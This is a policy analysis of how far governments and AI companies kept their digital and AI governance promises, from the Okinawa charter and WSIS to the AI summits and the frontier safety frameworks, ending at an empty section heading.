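How much governments had to give up to keep a promise explains more. Sending an official to a committee takes little, while paying for networks abroad or letting opponents speak can be a large sacrifice. This explanation risks being circular, because whatever governments failed to do looks like a large sacrifice afterwards. The negotiations offer a check, since governments tend to resist at the time what they expect to be a burden later. Donors opposed a worldwide fund before Geneva, China and its allies fought the paragraphs on free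 expression, and the United States announced months before Tunis that it would keep its role in the root zone. These were governments that would have had to act, and all three promises were ignored. Governments did not resist the task force, the finance review or the forum in this way, and all three went ahead.

Resistance does not fully predict whether or when promises were kept. The expert network met no resistance and still started nearly two years late. The United States did give up its role in the root zone in 2016, mostly for reasons unconnected with the Tunis promise.

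Dobson, in *G7 France*, a 2026 book on the G7's record, found that high compliance on development came from "low-cost actions directly within leaders' control". This finding combines low cost with control, and the sixteen promises only partly separate the two. Governments fully kept none of the several costly promises that they could have kept alone. But almost every low-cost promise was also one that governments could keep alone, so the table cannot show whether low cost is enough when a promise depends on others.

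### Wording, staff and monitoring

The Irish Times' *Summit ends with worthy goals* described the Okinawa communiqué at the time as "almost exclusively aspirational" and picked out the task force as one of its few concrete proposals. But precise wording did not guarantee that a promise would be kept. The expert network missed its deadline, while the Lyon Group's work continued without one. The forum and enhanced cooperation each had a named official and a date, but only the forum had an agreed meaning.

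*The 2001 G8 Compliance Report* (Kirton, Kokotsis and Juricevic, 2001), from the University of Toronto, allows a rough second test. It sets the compliance scores of twelve Okinawa commitments beside their marks out of 6 on the ambition scale. The five commitments marked 5 or 6 averaged +0.86 for compliance, the five marked 4 averaged +0.80, and the two marked 3 averaged +0.70. More exact and ambitious promises therefore did slightly better, but the evidence is weak. The two marked 3 were trade, with a perfect compliance score, and terrorism, with +0.40, so much of the difference comes from terrorism alone.

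A secretariat and a budget may help governments keep a promise, or governments may pay for the staff of bodies they already want. The forum has survived for twenty years with a small secretariat and about $1 million a year in donations. The DOT Force had the World Bank and the UN Development Programme as its secretariat and closed in under two years. The customs ban had the support of the WTO's permanent staff and still expired. Enhanced cooperation had no office of its own, but governments disagreed about what it meant, so they had little reason to open one.

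These cases provide almost no evidence about whether early monitoring helps. Researchers graded the G8's promises within a year, while nobody checked the Geneva targets worldwide until 2010, and the G8's promises were better kept. But they were also easier to keep, so either early monitoring or easier promises could explain the difference. Testing the effect of monitoring would require comparing similar promises, some checked early and some not.

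### Markets and renewals

Markets explain the results for promises about outcomes well, but hardly explain the rest of the table. Phone companies delivered the only outcome counted as implemented, while schools, which depended on ministries, lagged. This supports the narrow conclusion that a government can safely promise an outcome that companies are about to deliver, though it deserves little credit for the result.

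The customs ban could be renewed only by consensus, which explains how it ended. The forum's three renewals could have gone to a vote, but its survival is weak evidence that voting protected it. Ministers failed to renew the customs ban at three of twelve conferences. With the same one-in-four risk at each renewal, the forum would still have survived all three 42 per cent of the time. The number of renewals also matters, because at that risk a promise that comes up for renewal twelve times has only a 3 per cent chance of never lapsing.

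### Larger samples of summit promises

The average compliance score for all G7 subjects and years is 78 per cent, according to Kirton (2025), in *G7 AI Governance*.

Scott, in *G7 France*, gives an average score of 74 per cent for commitments on digital technology, AI and quantum technology, with a peak of 100 for the year 2000. Scott also gives 72 per cent as the lowest score for any year, which means the average should be at least 75. With either average, digital promises have fared about as well as others. Researchers have graded only 22 of the 332 commitments that Scott counts in this field.

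Older figures are higher. The G8 Research Group's *G7/8 Summit Compliance Data Sets by Issue, 1985-2013* (2015) lists fourteen ICT commitments with an average of +0.69, or about 85 per cent. The G7 Research Group gives +0.49, or about 75 per cent, for all subjects. But several of the fourteen concern other matters, such as banking rules, foreign investment or counterfeit goods. The six that are clearly about ICT average +0.82, or 91 per cent, and half of those concern the DOT Force and its follow-up, so the digital score for that period largely reflects the work of one committee.

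The latest full assessment, *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026), graded 20 of the summit's 148 commitments and found average compliance of 80 per cent, down from 90 to 96 per cent for the previous four summits. The six digital commitments averaged 91 per cent. One of them, to work with developing countries to "close digital divides", scored 94 per cent, a quarter of a century after the G8 made much the same promise at Okinawa. The lowest score, 31 per cent, went to a promise to develop a roadmap for trade in critical minerals. The G7 could have written the roadmap alone, but it was supposed to set minimum standards for a market in which members have commercial interests, so a promise to produce a document can fail when its contents would cost somebody money.

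The sixteen promises score below the G7's average. On a scale of +1 for implemented, 0 for partly implemented and -1 for ignored or reversed, they average +0.19, or 59 per cent. The five made by the G8 at Okinawa and Genoa average 80 per cent, close to the usual G7 mark, and the eleven made by larger groups average 50 per cent. This gap doesn't necessarily mean that small groups keep promises better, because the larger groups made all the promises about outcomes and control, and they did better than the G8 on promises about bodies.

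### What treaties achieve

If binding treaties often fail, we should expect less of declarations. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, summarises a 2022 review that they and colleagues published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The reviewers put the results of 224 studies of the effects of multilateral treaties on a common statistical scale. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently did what governments intended. Those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security showed no measurable effect overall.

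Outside trade and finance, the reviewers compared four kinds of procedure that drafters can include in a treaty: complaints, oversight, transparency and enforcement (penalties such as fines or expulsion). Only enforcement was associated with better results. Treaties also seemed to achieve less when more countries negotiated them, perhaps because drafters weaken the text until everyone can accept it. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the most harmful associations, including one with worse human rights practices. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign such treaties for diplomatic credit and face few consequences for breaking them. Tunisia's government seems to have hoped for similar credit from hosting WSIS.

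The finding on transparency and oversight weakens the case that better monitoring would have rescued the Geneva targets. The finding on enforcement needs more caution, because governments choose which treaties carry penalties and may accept them mainly for rules they already mean to obey. Penalties would then accompany success without causing it. None of the sixteen promises carried a penalty, so the table cannot test this finding. The long life of the customs ban fits the finding on trade.

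### How far the pattern can be trusted

Sixteen promises is a small sample, and many of them are not independent of one another. The Okinawa customs clause and the WTO ban cover the same practice, two rows come from the same passage on enhanced cooperation, and all three verdicts on outcomes come from the same ITU-led review. The table probably contains closer to ten independent cases than sixteen.

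The selection of these seven cases also favours promises that somebody fought over or built something on, because those left enough of a record to write about. A random sample of the 54 commitments in the Okinawa Charter would be mostly promises to "foster" or "encourage", which nobody could have graded.

Governments implemented four of the five promises about bodies and none of the four about money or control. If class made no difference, there would be about a 4 per cent chance that all four successes were promises about bodies. The pattern is fragile, because changing the start of enhanced cooperation from "implemented" to "partly" raises that chance to 12 per cent. The classes and the verdicts also rest on the same judgement. The order of the classes is plausible, and the Toronto results fit most of it, but the exact shares for each class mean little.

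### Declarations as agenda-setters

Defenders of declarations argue that a summit matters mainly because it decides what governments talk about and in what words, so counting kept promises misses the point. Kokotsis and colleagues judged that Okinawa was most productive "as an agenda-setting summit". The DOT Force's report card, published by the Markle Foundation (2022), asserts that its approach had become a model for other projects run by international organisations and companies. The treaty review also gives this view some support, because studies found larger effects when they measured from a treaty's signing than from its ratification or entry into force. This suggests that the negotiations themselves can change behaviour, though the same result could arise if governments sign when they are about to act anyway.

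The case that the declaration led to change would be stronger if documents from the time showed officials citing it as a reason for acting. It would also be stronger if attention to the declaration's subject rose after the summit and stayed up, compared with similar subjects the summit left out, and if countries that took part more fully changed more than those that took part less.

The first kind exists mainly for institutions. Hart's respondents credited the DOT Force with aid programmes, and the working group that proposed the Internet Governance Forum existed because the Geneva summit had asked for it. For policy, *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice on the international recruitment* shows how researchers can test the influence of another non-binding text, a World Health Organization code on hiring health workers from abroad. Researchers questioned informed people in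 four rich countries eleven months after the code's adoption and again after four years. Both times, most reported no significant change in policy or regulation as a direct result of the code. The researchers pointed to the need for incentives that match governments' own interests, institutions that promote compliance, and well-resourced groups that press for action. Interior ministries, the Council of Europe's committee and police networks provided much of this support for cybercrime measures, while free expression relied mainly on campaigners.

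The second kind of evidence is mostly discouraging. Scott's figures show that 271 of the G7's 332 digital commitments date from 2016 or later. If Okinawa had put the subject firmly on the agenda, one would expect more of them to be earlier. In 2014, ten years after Geneva, the ITU complained that none of the main papers feeding into the UN's next development goals focused on ICT. The goals governments adopted in 2015 did include a target on internet access in the least developed countries, but it was one of 169.

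The vocabulary has lasted better, though "digital divide" was already in use before Okinawa and would probably have spread anyway. The G7's record on AI looks similar. Kirton counts 24 AI commitments at the 2018 summit in Charlevoix, Canada, and only two across the next four summits. The number rose to 6 in 2023 and 25 in 2024, after the release of ChatGPT, so events probably did more than the Charlevoix text to return AI to the summit agenda.

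## What governments promised at the AI summits

In November 2023, eleven months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the British government hosted the first international summit on the dangers of AI at Bletchley Park. Summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi followed, and governments issued at least one non-binding declaration at each. The table shows who endorsed them, with separate columns for the United States and China, which lead in the technology, and for the United Kingdom, which started the series.

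| Summit | Endorsed by | United States | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 1 to 2 November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in October 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul (leaders), 21 May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | No |
| Seoul (ministers), 22 May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | No |
| Paris, 10 to 11 February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | No | No | Yes |
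| New Delhi, February 2026 | 88 countries and organisations on 21 February, 91 by 24 February | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Totals for the New Delhi Declaration differ because governments kept joining. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) gives the Indian IT ministry's dated figures, which rose from 88 to 91 when Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined. An undated list from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has 92 names: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency.

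### Bletchley and the science report

Governments at Bletchley warned that the most capable AI models, which they called "frontier" AI, could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm." Most of the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) describes risks or encourages others to act. Three of the governments' statements about their own plans can be checked. They looked forward to meeting again in 2024, resolved to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety, and said they would build "risk-based policies" in their own countries.

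Governments met again in Seoul on schedule. On research, the main result was the International AI Safety Report, which the Bletchley Declaration does not mention. After the Bletchley summit, the British government told the UK Parliament that Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, would lead a report on the state of the science. He and his colleagues had an interim version ready for Seoul and published the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser for the second edition, and more than 100 experts contributed. The United States reportedly withheld its backing from that edition.

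Governments kept this promise, and the summit clearly caused the result. The UN now has a scientific panel on AI, which Bengio also co-chairs and which published its first report in July 2026. So without Bletchley, governments would probably still have something similar by now, but it would have come about two years later.

It is harder to credit the summit with progress on the promise to build policies. The EU had been working on its AI Act since 2021. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2026 the EU postponed the act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months. In June 2026 the US president signed an order setting up a voluntary arrangement under which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. The act and the order could both count as risk-based policy, since the governments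 at Bletchley had agreed that their approaches might differ. Governments have at best partly kept the promise, and the declaration probably had little to do with what they did.

### Seoul: a network and a missed deadline

In Seoul, the leaders announced a "shared ambition to develop an international network" of public bodies that study and test AI. Britain had set up the first AI Safety Institute around the time of Bletchley, and the United States soon had one too. The British institute grew out of a task force that the government had announced in April 2023, before it announced the summit, so Britain would probably have had such a body without the summit. It is less certain that a network linking the institutes would have formed without the summits. The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024.

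The institutes have since dropped the word "safety" from their names. In February 2025 the British government renamed its own the AI Security Institute, and that June the US government turned its institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In December 2025 the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The work has continued under the new names. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) reports that the American centre still convenes an international network of institutes, and in May 2026 the centre announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. Governments implemented this promise, though the American centre may be losing influence. The June 2026 order gave the Treasury and the security agencies the lead on access to new models, and gave the centre's parent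 agency a consultative role.

The ministers made a more specific promise the next day. They planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the point at which a model's risks would be "severe absent appropriate mitigations", and to define the capabilities that could take a model past it, such as helping someone make a chemical or biological weapon, or evading human control. They were to develop proposals by the Paris summit, less than nine months later, according to the full text in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The headline of Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* described this as a plan to set "red lines".

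Neither the Paris statement nor the New Delhi Declaration contains thresholds or mentions the plan. Individual governments worked on the question, but the signatories as a group ignored the promise. In July 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres still listed red lines among his four priorities for AI, according to IISD (2026).

The weak wording ("plan to", "with the ambition of") made the promise easy to drop. Governments also had a reason to avoid agreeing on a threshold, because any that accepted one would have to say what it would do when a company in its own country crossed it. The change of host probably contributed too, since France had its own plans for the next summit and no permanent staff existed to remind ministers what they had planned in Seoul. Companies made their own pledges in Seoul and set their own thresholds.

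### Paris: two refusals

The French hosts widened the agenda to jobs, energy, open models and access for poorer countries. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* complained that the summit had abandoned the caution of the earlier ones. The US vice-president, J.D. Vance, criticised "hand-wringing about safety" at the summit, and his government did not sign the final statement. The United Kingdom also refused to sign, saying that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

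The text on the website of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) contains three items that can be checked:

- The signatories reaffirmed their commitment to start a UN dialogue on AI governance and a UN scientific panel. Both now exist.
- They welcomed an observatory on the energy use of AI, to be run with the International Energy Agency. Climate Action's *Leaders from government, business and international organisations* reports that the agency's director used the summit to announce its opening date, 10 April 2025. It opened that month.
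- They announced a platform to support AI projects in the public interest, which its founding members "have launched". The launch was therefore complete when governments signed.

All three promises are about setting up new bodies, and governments kept promises of that kind most reliably after Okinawa, Geneva and Tunis. The signatories deserve little credit for the first, because all UN members had already made the same commitment in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024. The second was largely the agency's own work.

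The two refusals had little practical effect. Britain went on running its institute and released the 2026 safety report, and the United States kept its testing centre and sent an official to the UN dialogue. Neither government had to give up anything by staying out, so the refusals mostly expressed a position on AI regulation and, in Britain's case, perhaps also on relations with Washington.

### New Delhi: everyone signs

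A year later the United States endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, along with China, Russia, the United Kingdom and the other G7 countries. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the same summit that the United States would "totally reject" global governance of AI. Brookings suggests the endorsement may mean that Washington will accept cooperation as long as it is voluntary.

The text supports a simpler explanation, that the declaration required almost nothing. The word "voluntary" appears in it ten times. Governments "take note of" six groups of initiatives and documents, and "recognize" others. They use "will" about their own future work only once, when they promise to "foster shared understanding", which is too vague to grade. Under the Toronto researchers' 2026 rules, the declaration would yield few commitments or none. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New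 Delhi Declaration* (2026) called the week "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments".

The text also shows how far the agenda had moved from safety. It never uses the words "safety" or "risk", although it has a section on secure and trusted AI. Safety was still discussed at the event, where Bengio presented his report, but Brookings called the summit "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference". India had opened it to the public, and 300,000 people came.

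At Bletchley, governments resolved to "intensify and sustain" their cooperation on frontier risks, including through "future international AI Safety Summits". They continued this in Seoul, though under a different summit title. The next two hosts called their meetings the AI Action Summit and the AI Impact Summit and gave frontier risks a minor place. Governments had therefore reversed the summit part of this promise within about fifteen months. The institutes have continued their technical cooperation, so "partly implemented" is a fairer verdict on the whole promise than "reversed".

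There are reasonable arguments for and against this shift. Poorer countries feared being excluded from AI more than they feared the technology, and a series that ignored them would have had little claim to represent the world. But many other bodies already dealt with development. Just before Paris, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Future of the AI Summit Series* that no other forum was dedicated to the most capable systems. They proposed two tracks, a smaller one on advanced AI for the countries and companies that lead in it, and a wider one on public benefits.

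### What New Delhi offered poorer countries

Access to AI was the declaration's central theme. In it, governments "recognize the importance" of making AI resources cheaper and easier to get, and "take note of" a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, "a voluntary and non-binding framework" meant to promote such access. They name no sum of money, donor, quantity of computing power or date.

In diplomatic usage "take note of" implies no approval, so it is weaker than "welcomed", the word governments used in Tunis for the Digital Solidarity Fund. By the rule used above for the early promises, the access clause is not a promise, so governments cannot break it. Most of the endorsers have also endorsed similar language before. The texts from Bletchley, Seoul and Paris all mention closing digital divides, as the G8 had at Okinawa.

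According to Tanner and colleagues, the UN's scientific panel estimates that the United States has roughly 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15 per cent, leaving about 10 per cent for all other countries.

The two leading countries' offers are mostly commercial. At the New Delhi summit, the United States promoted a programme to export American chips, cloud services and models, supported by finance from several government agencies and volunteers from the Peace Corps, its overseas volunteer service. Partners could build "sovereign" systems on top of this technology and keep sensitive data at home. China has helped other countries mainly by releasing models that anyone can download. It has also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and 29 countries signed the agreement to create it in July 2026. Participants in a Brookings discussion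 that month noted that no Western countries and few African ones had signed, and described the project as more about optics than clear commitments.

Companies may spread AI quickly, as they spread mobile phones after the Geneva summit, and a government could then claim that the hopes expressed in New Delhi had come true. But access to a model on American servers can end overnight, whereas a country that owned a phone network could keep running it even if its supplier's government objected. After the US government held up Anthropic's model Fable 5 in June 2026, many members of Pax Silica, an American-led group on supply chains for chips and AI, wanted reassurance that they would keep access to the leading models.

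The list of endorsers also weakens the text. Nigeria and South Africa signed in Paris, but neither endorsed this text, which was written largely for countries like theirs. Iran's government endorsed its language on "meaningful and affordable connectivity" weeks after the country's January internet shutdown.

### A series without a secretariat

Governments will hold another AI summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). The Swiss government expects to spend about six million francs on it and has put Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, in charge of carrying out its aims. La Télé's *Sommet sur l’IA 2027 à Genève* (2026) gives the motto as "Bridging Innovation and Trust", so safety may get somewhat more attention than it did in New Delhi.

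The intervals between summits are growing. Less than seven months passed between Bletchley and Seoul, almost nine between Seoul and Paris, and a year between Paris and New Delhi. Geneva will come 16 months after New Delhi. Meanwhile, AI models have been improving faster than ever.

The 2025 memo also recommended a small permanent secretariat and a multi-year plan. A July 2026 update, *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026), found that hosts were in place through 2028 but that the series still depended on informal arrangements, an ad hoc secretariat and each host's choice of agenda. Unlike the customs ban, the series therefore needs no renewal vote, and nobody can veto it. But it could end quietly if no government offered to host, and each host can drop what the last one started.

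### The G20's perfect score

Two months before Bletchley, leaders of the G20, a group of large rich and developing economies, promised in New Delhi to "promote international cooperation and further discussions on international governance for AI". The *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report* (Raina and Batra, 2024), compiled with the G20 Research Group in Toronto, gave all 20 members +1 for compliance, an average of 100 per cent.

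To earn it, a member had to act on both parts of the promise between September 2023 and October 2024. The researchers set a low standard, accepting spoken support as evidence and not requiring actions to be new.

The first entry, for example, is Argentina's. Ten days after the summit, the country helped to organise a seminar on making websites accessible, which included a panel on AI. In October it held a conference on AI and digital sovereignty. In May 2024 it joined a group of countries that support the G7's code of conduct for AI developers, and took part in adopting the Council of Europe's convention on AI, a binding treaty and the strongest item on the list.

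The researchers also counted a UN General Assembly resolution on AI, adopted by consensus in March 2024. Because it was adopted by consensus, the other 18 countries in the G20 could claim credit for it too. It dealt with both cooperation and rules, so under these definitions it might have earned a full mark by itself. In that case, nearly every government would have complied with the G20's promise, including governments that never made the promise.

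The score is accurate, as was the G8's score for the DOT Force, because the leaders promised to talk and did. They would have talked anyway, since Britain had already announced its summit and ChatGPT had made AI hard for any government to avoid.

### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN promises went further because they required governments to create institutions. In 2025, the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance as part of carrying out the Global Digital Compact. The panel has 40 members from all the UN's regions, and Bengio chairs it with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa.

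In its preliminary report of 1 July 2026, the panel warned that it may be too late to act on a danger by the time the evidence is clear. It also found that the capacity of AI agents to carry out software tasks was doubling roughly every four to seven months, while reliable ways to control them lagged behind. The chairs declined to recommend policies, arguing that doing so would politicise the panel's work. This may help keep hostile governments involved, but it also lets any government avoid drawing conclusions from the findings.

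The Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, in the same week as the yearly WSIS Forum. All 193 UN members could attend, and 163 sent delegations. More than 3,000 people took part, including over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026). Like the Internet Governance Forum, the Dialogue produces a summary of the discussion but makes no decisions.

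Before the meeting, the organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put building poorer countries' capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. This helps explain the New Delhi text better than any single host's preferences do.

In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report*, civil society groups called the first session a welcome beginning and asked for changes to the second, in New York in May 2027. Some participants in the Brookings discussion found the Geneva talks abstract. They also pointed out that the panel has a three-year term, while the Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session. The Internet Governance Forum began with a five-year mandate. Governments have so far implemented both promises because of the Compact, and the AI summits at most added support.

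### A public tracker in 2027

The Toronto researchers grade the G7 and the G20 every year, but the AI summits have had no regular equivalent. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other technology companies founded in 2016, has offered to fill the gap. After New Delhi, it promised in *Building Momentum* to track the commitments from all four summits and to state "exactly where we stand on implementation". On the first day of the UN Dialogue, it announced a Global AI Progress Hub, which will begin to track actions from summits and other forums, and a yearly independent report based on the hub's data. It expects to open the hub to the public in spring 2027, shortly before the Geneva summit (Partnership on AI, 2026).

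That would be about three and a half years after Bletchley, whereas the first worldwide check of the Geneva connection targets came seven years after Geneva. It is early enough for the results to embarrass somebody, if the hub records failures. Its organisers have invited organisations to document their own actions and progress, and organisations have little reason to report something they never did. That record would include the energy observatory and leave out the Seoul thresholds. To catch the thresholds, the staff would have to start from the declarations and look for what is missing, as their promise in February implied they would.

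## What AI companies promised governments

At the AI summits, governments mostly promised meetings, reports and new bodies. Companies made promises about how they would build and release AI, which could cost them far more to keep. They made one of the two main sets of pledges to the White House in 2023 and the other to the British and South Korean governments in Seoul in May 2024. Both sets were voluntary and had no penalties for breaking them.

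### The White House commitments

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. All intended to honour the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force.

At first the companies' commitments applied only to models more powerful than any then available, so a company that never built one had little to do. In September the White House changed this to models more powerful than the company's own best. A later administration rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI but left the commitments in place.

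Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence from before the end of 2024 that each of the 16 companies had met them. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest. The average score was 53 per cent, with OpenAI highest at 83 and Apple lowest at 13.

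| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Have insiders and outsiders attack models to find dangers ("red-teaming") | 35% |
| Share information about risks with other companies and governments | 53% |
| Protect model weights from theft | 17% or 23% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Mark or trace AI-made audio and images | 92% |
| Publish what models can do, their limits and the results of safety tests | 64% |
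| Research risks to society, including bias and privacy | 55% |
| Use AI on society's greatest challenges | 35% |

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them has the model. Wang and colleagues report the companies' average score for protecting them as 17 per cent in their summary and 23 per cent in their results, because the software company Palantir has no points in one part of the paper and full marks in another. The companies earned 8 of a possible 48 points without Palantir's and 11 with them. Companies did worst on this commitment either way.

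### Why silence counted as failure

The researchers used only documents that the companies had published. A company scored 1 on an indicator if these documents showed that it had done what the indicator described, and 0 otherwise. A company with excellent security that never described it would therefore score 0 on security, although only the sixth commitment required companies to publish anything.

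Wang and colleagues defend this rule by noting that the companies made their pledges in public and say they support transparency. They accept that describing in full how a company guards its weights could help a thief. But each of the three indicators on weights was met by at least one company, so the others could probably have disclosed more without much danger. The low score shows that companies revealed little about their security, but it is only weak evidence that the security was poor.

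In other respects the scoring was generous. Eight of the 16 companies made no audio or image models but received full points for marking such content. Without those 32 automatic points, the overall average would be 50 per cent. Every company also earned a point for sharing information because all had joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, by signing agreements that let the institute test their models.

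The first seven signatories averaged 69 per cent and the September group 45, although both had more than 15 months to act. The researchers suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, the scores partly reflect what companies would have done without the White House. Every company reported its models' capabilities, for example, which helps sell them. The companies partly implemented the commitments, but the published evidence isn't enough to tell how much these changed their behaviour. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report on this themselves, for instance six months after making a pledge.

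### The Seoul promise not to build

In Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to MLex (2025), Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined them on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text.

Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit, explaining how it would test its most capable models and what it would do if they proved dangerous. Each was to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be "intolerable" unless reduced, and to explain how it would reduce the risk. If it could not, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

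Suppose a company decides that it would be intolerable for a model to help an untrained person make a biological weapon. It tests each new model for this ability. If a model has it, the company adds safeguards, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests and stronger protection against theft of the weights. If the filter fails in testing, the company must not release the model. If the model is too dangerous even to keep, because someone could steal it, the company must stop developing it.

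Because governments never agreed on thresholds, each company decided for itself what was intolerable. The text also allowed companies' approaches to "evolve" if they published their reasons. A company could therefore raise a threshold that its next model was about to cross, explain why, and claim to have kept its word.

### Who published a framework

Twelve of the twenty signatories published frameworks: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by an American non-profit that tests AI models, names six that had not:

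- 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, all Chinese
- Inflection AI, from the United States
- Mistral AI, from France
- the Technology Innovation Institute, from Abu Dhabi

The other two signatories did less. IBM summarised how it already governed AI, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The number of companies with frameworks was still 12 in March 2026, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by Williams and Freund. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed.

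The companies partly kept their promise to publish frameworks, and the summit was probably part of the reason. Anthropic had published the first framework in September 2023, and by Anthropic's account, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones within a few months. The Seoul summit can therefore have prompted at most nine of the twelve frameworks. Some of those nine companies might have written one anyway as regulation approached in Europe, but a common deadline gave them a reason to do so by early 2025. xAI had only a draft by then and did not publish its final version until August.

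Fewer companies wrote down the promise to stop. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. Only six had both: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. So by the end of 2025, fewer than a third of the signatories had written the whole Seoul promise into their own policies.

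### What the frameworks promise

SaferAI, a non-profit that rates how AI companies manage risk, assessed all twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. Its paper, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), reports scores from 8 to 34 per cent, with a median of 18. The table shows these scores beside the White House scores where a company has both.

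| Company | SaferAI score for its framework | White House score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 80% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 83% |
| G42 | 24% | Not a signatory |
| Meta | 21% | 67% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 77% (Google) |
| Microsoft | 18% | 73% |
| Amazon | 18% | 67% |
| xAI | 16% | Not a signatory |
| Nvidia | 16% | 50% |
| Magic | 11% | Not a signatory |
| Naver | 10% | Not a signatory |
| Cohere | 8% | 43% |

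The two columns measure different things. Wang and colleagues looked for evidence of what companies had done, while SaferAI graded what companies promised in one document. SaferAI would therefore give a company that ignored its detailed framework a higher score than a careful company with a vague one. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual report on a model's abilities and test results, although it had committed to sharing such results. SaferAI's method did not lower xAI's score for this.

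The SaferAI scores are low partly because the researchers, who call their benchmark aspirational, took its criteria from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, which have had decades to develop their methods. A fairer comparison is with the best that AI companies already promise. A company that copied the strongest passage on each criterion from any of the twelve frameworks would score 54 per cent, three times the median. SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework, which came third.

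SaferAI found that none of the twelve companies promised to let outside testers publish their findings without interference. Nine made no promise to look for kinds of risk they had not already listed, and the other three barely touched on it. All twelve scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk they would accept. They used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without saying what would count as either. An outsider would often have no standard for judging whether a company had broken its promise.

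The evidence on what companies do with their frameworks comes largely from the companies themselves. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, rated five signatories in *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025), partly from their answers to a survey. It listed Anthropic and xAI as having substantially implemented their frameworks and OpenAI as still in progress, and it could not tell how far Google DeepMind and Meta had got. The missing Grok 4 model card is a reason to doubt xAI's rating.

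### Promises that weakened in revision

Google DeepMind and xAI revised their frameworks while SaferAI was studying them. In its February 2025 draft, xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in an emergency. In the final version, published in August, it wrote that it "may" notify them, and it dropped the commitment to outside testing. The draft also set specific limits on dangerous abilities. According to SaferAI, Grok 4, released in July, exceeded those limits in tests of hacking ability, and the final version no longer contained them.

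Google DeepMind made its thresholds vaguer. It had defined one as AI that speeds up AI research substantially, for example to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024, but the new version compared the rate only with "historical rates". It also allowed itself to justify releasing a model on the grounds that the model would add little risk beyond that of models competitors had already released. If every company reasoned this way, they could keep releasing models that were each slightly more dangerous than the last.

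Stelling and colleagues point out that a company may simplify a public document while improving its practice. But the Seoul text required companies to give public reasons for such changes, and neither company explained its changes clearly. On SaferAI's account, that makes these revisions harder to defend under the text than Anthropic's much larger one, which came with a long explanation.

### Anthropic and the promise to pause

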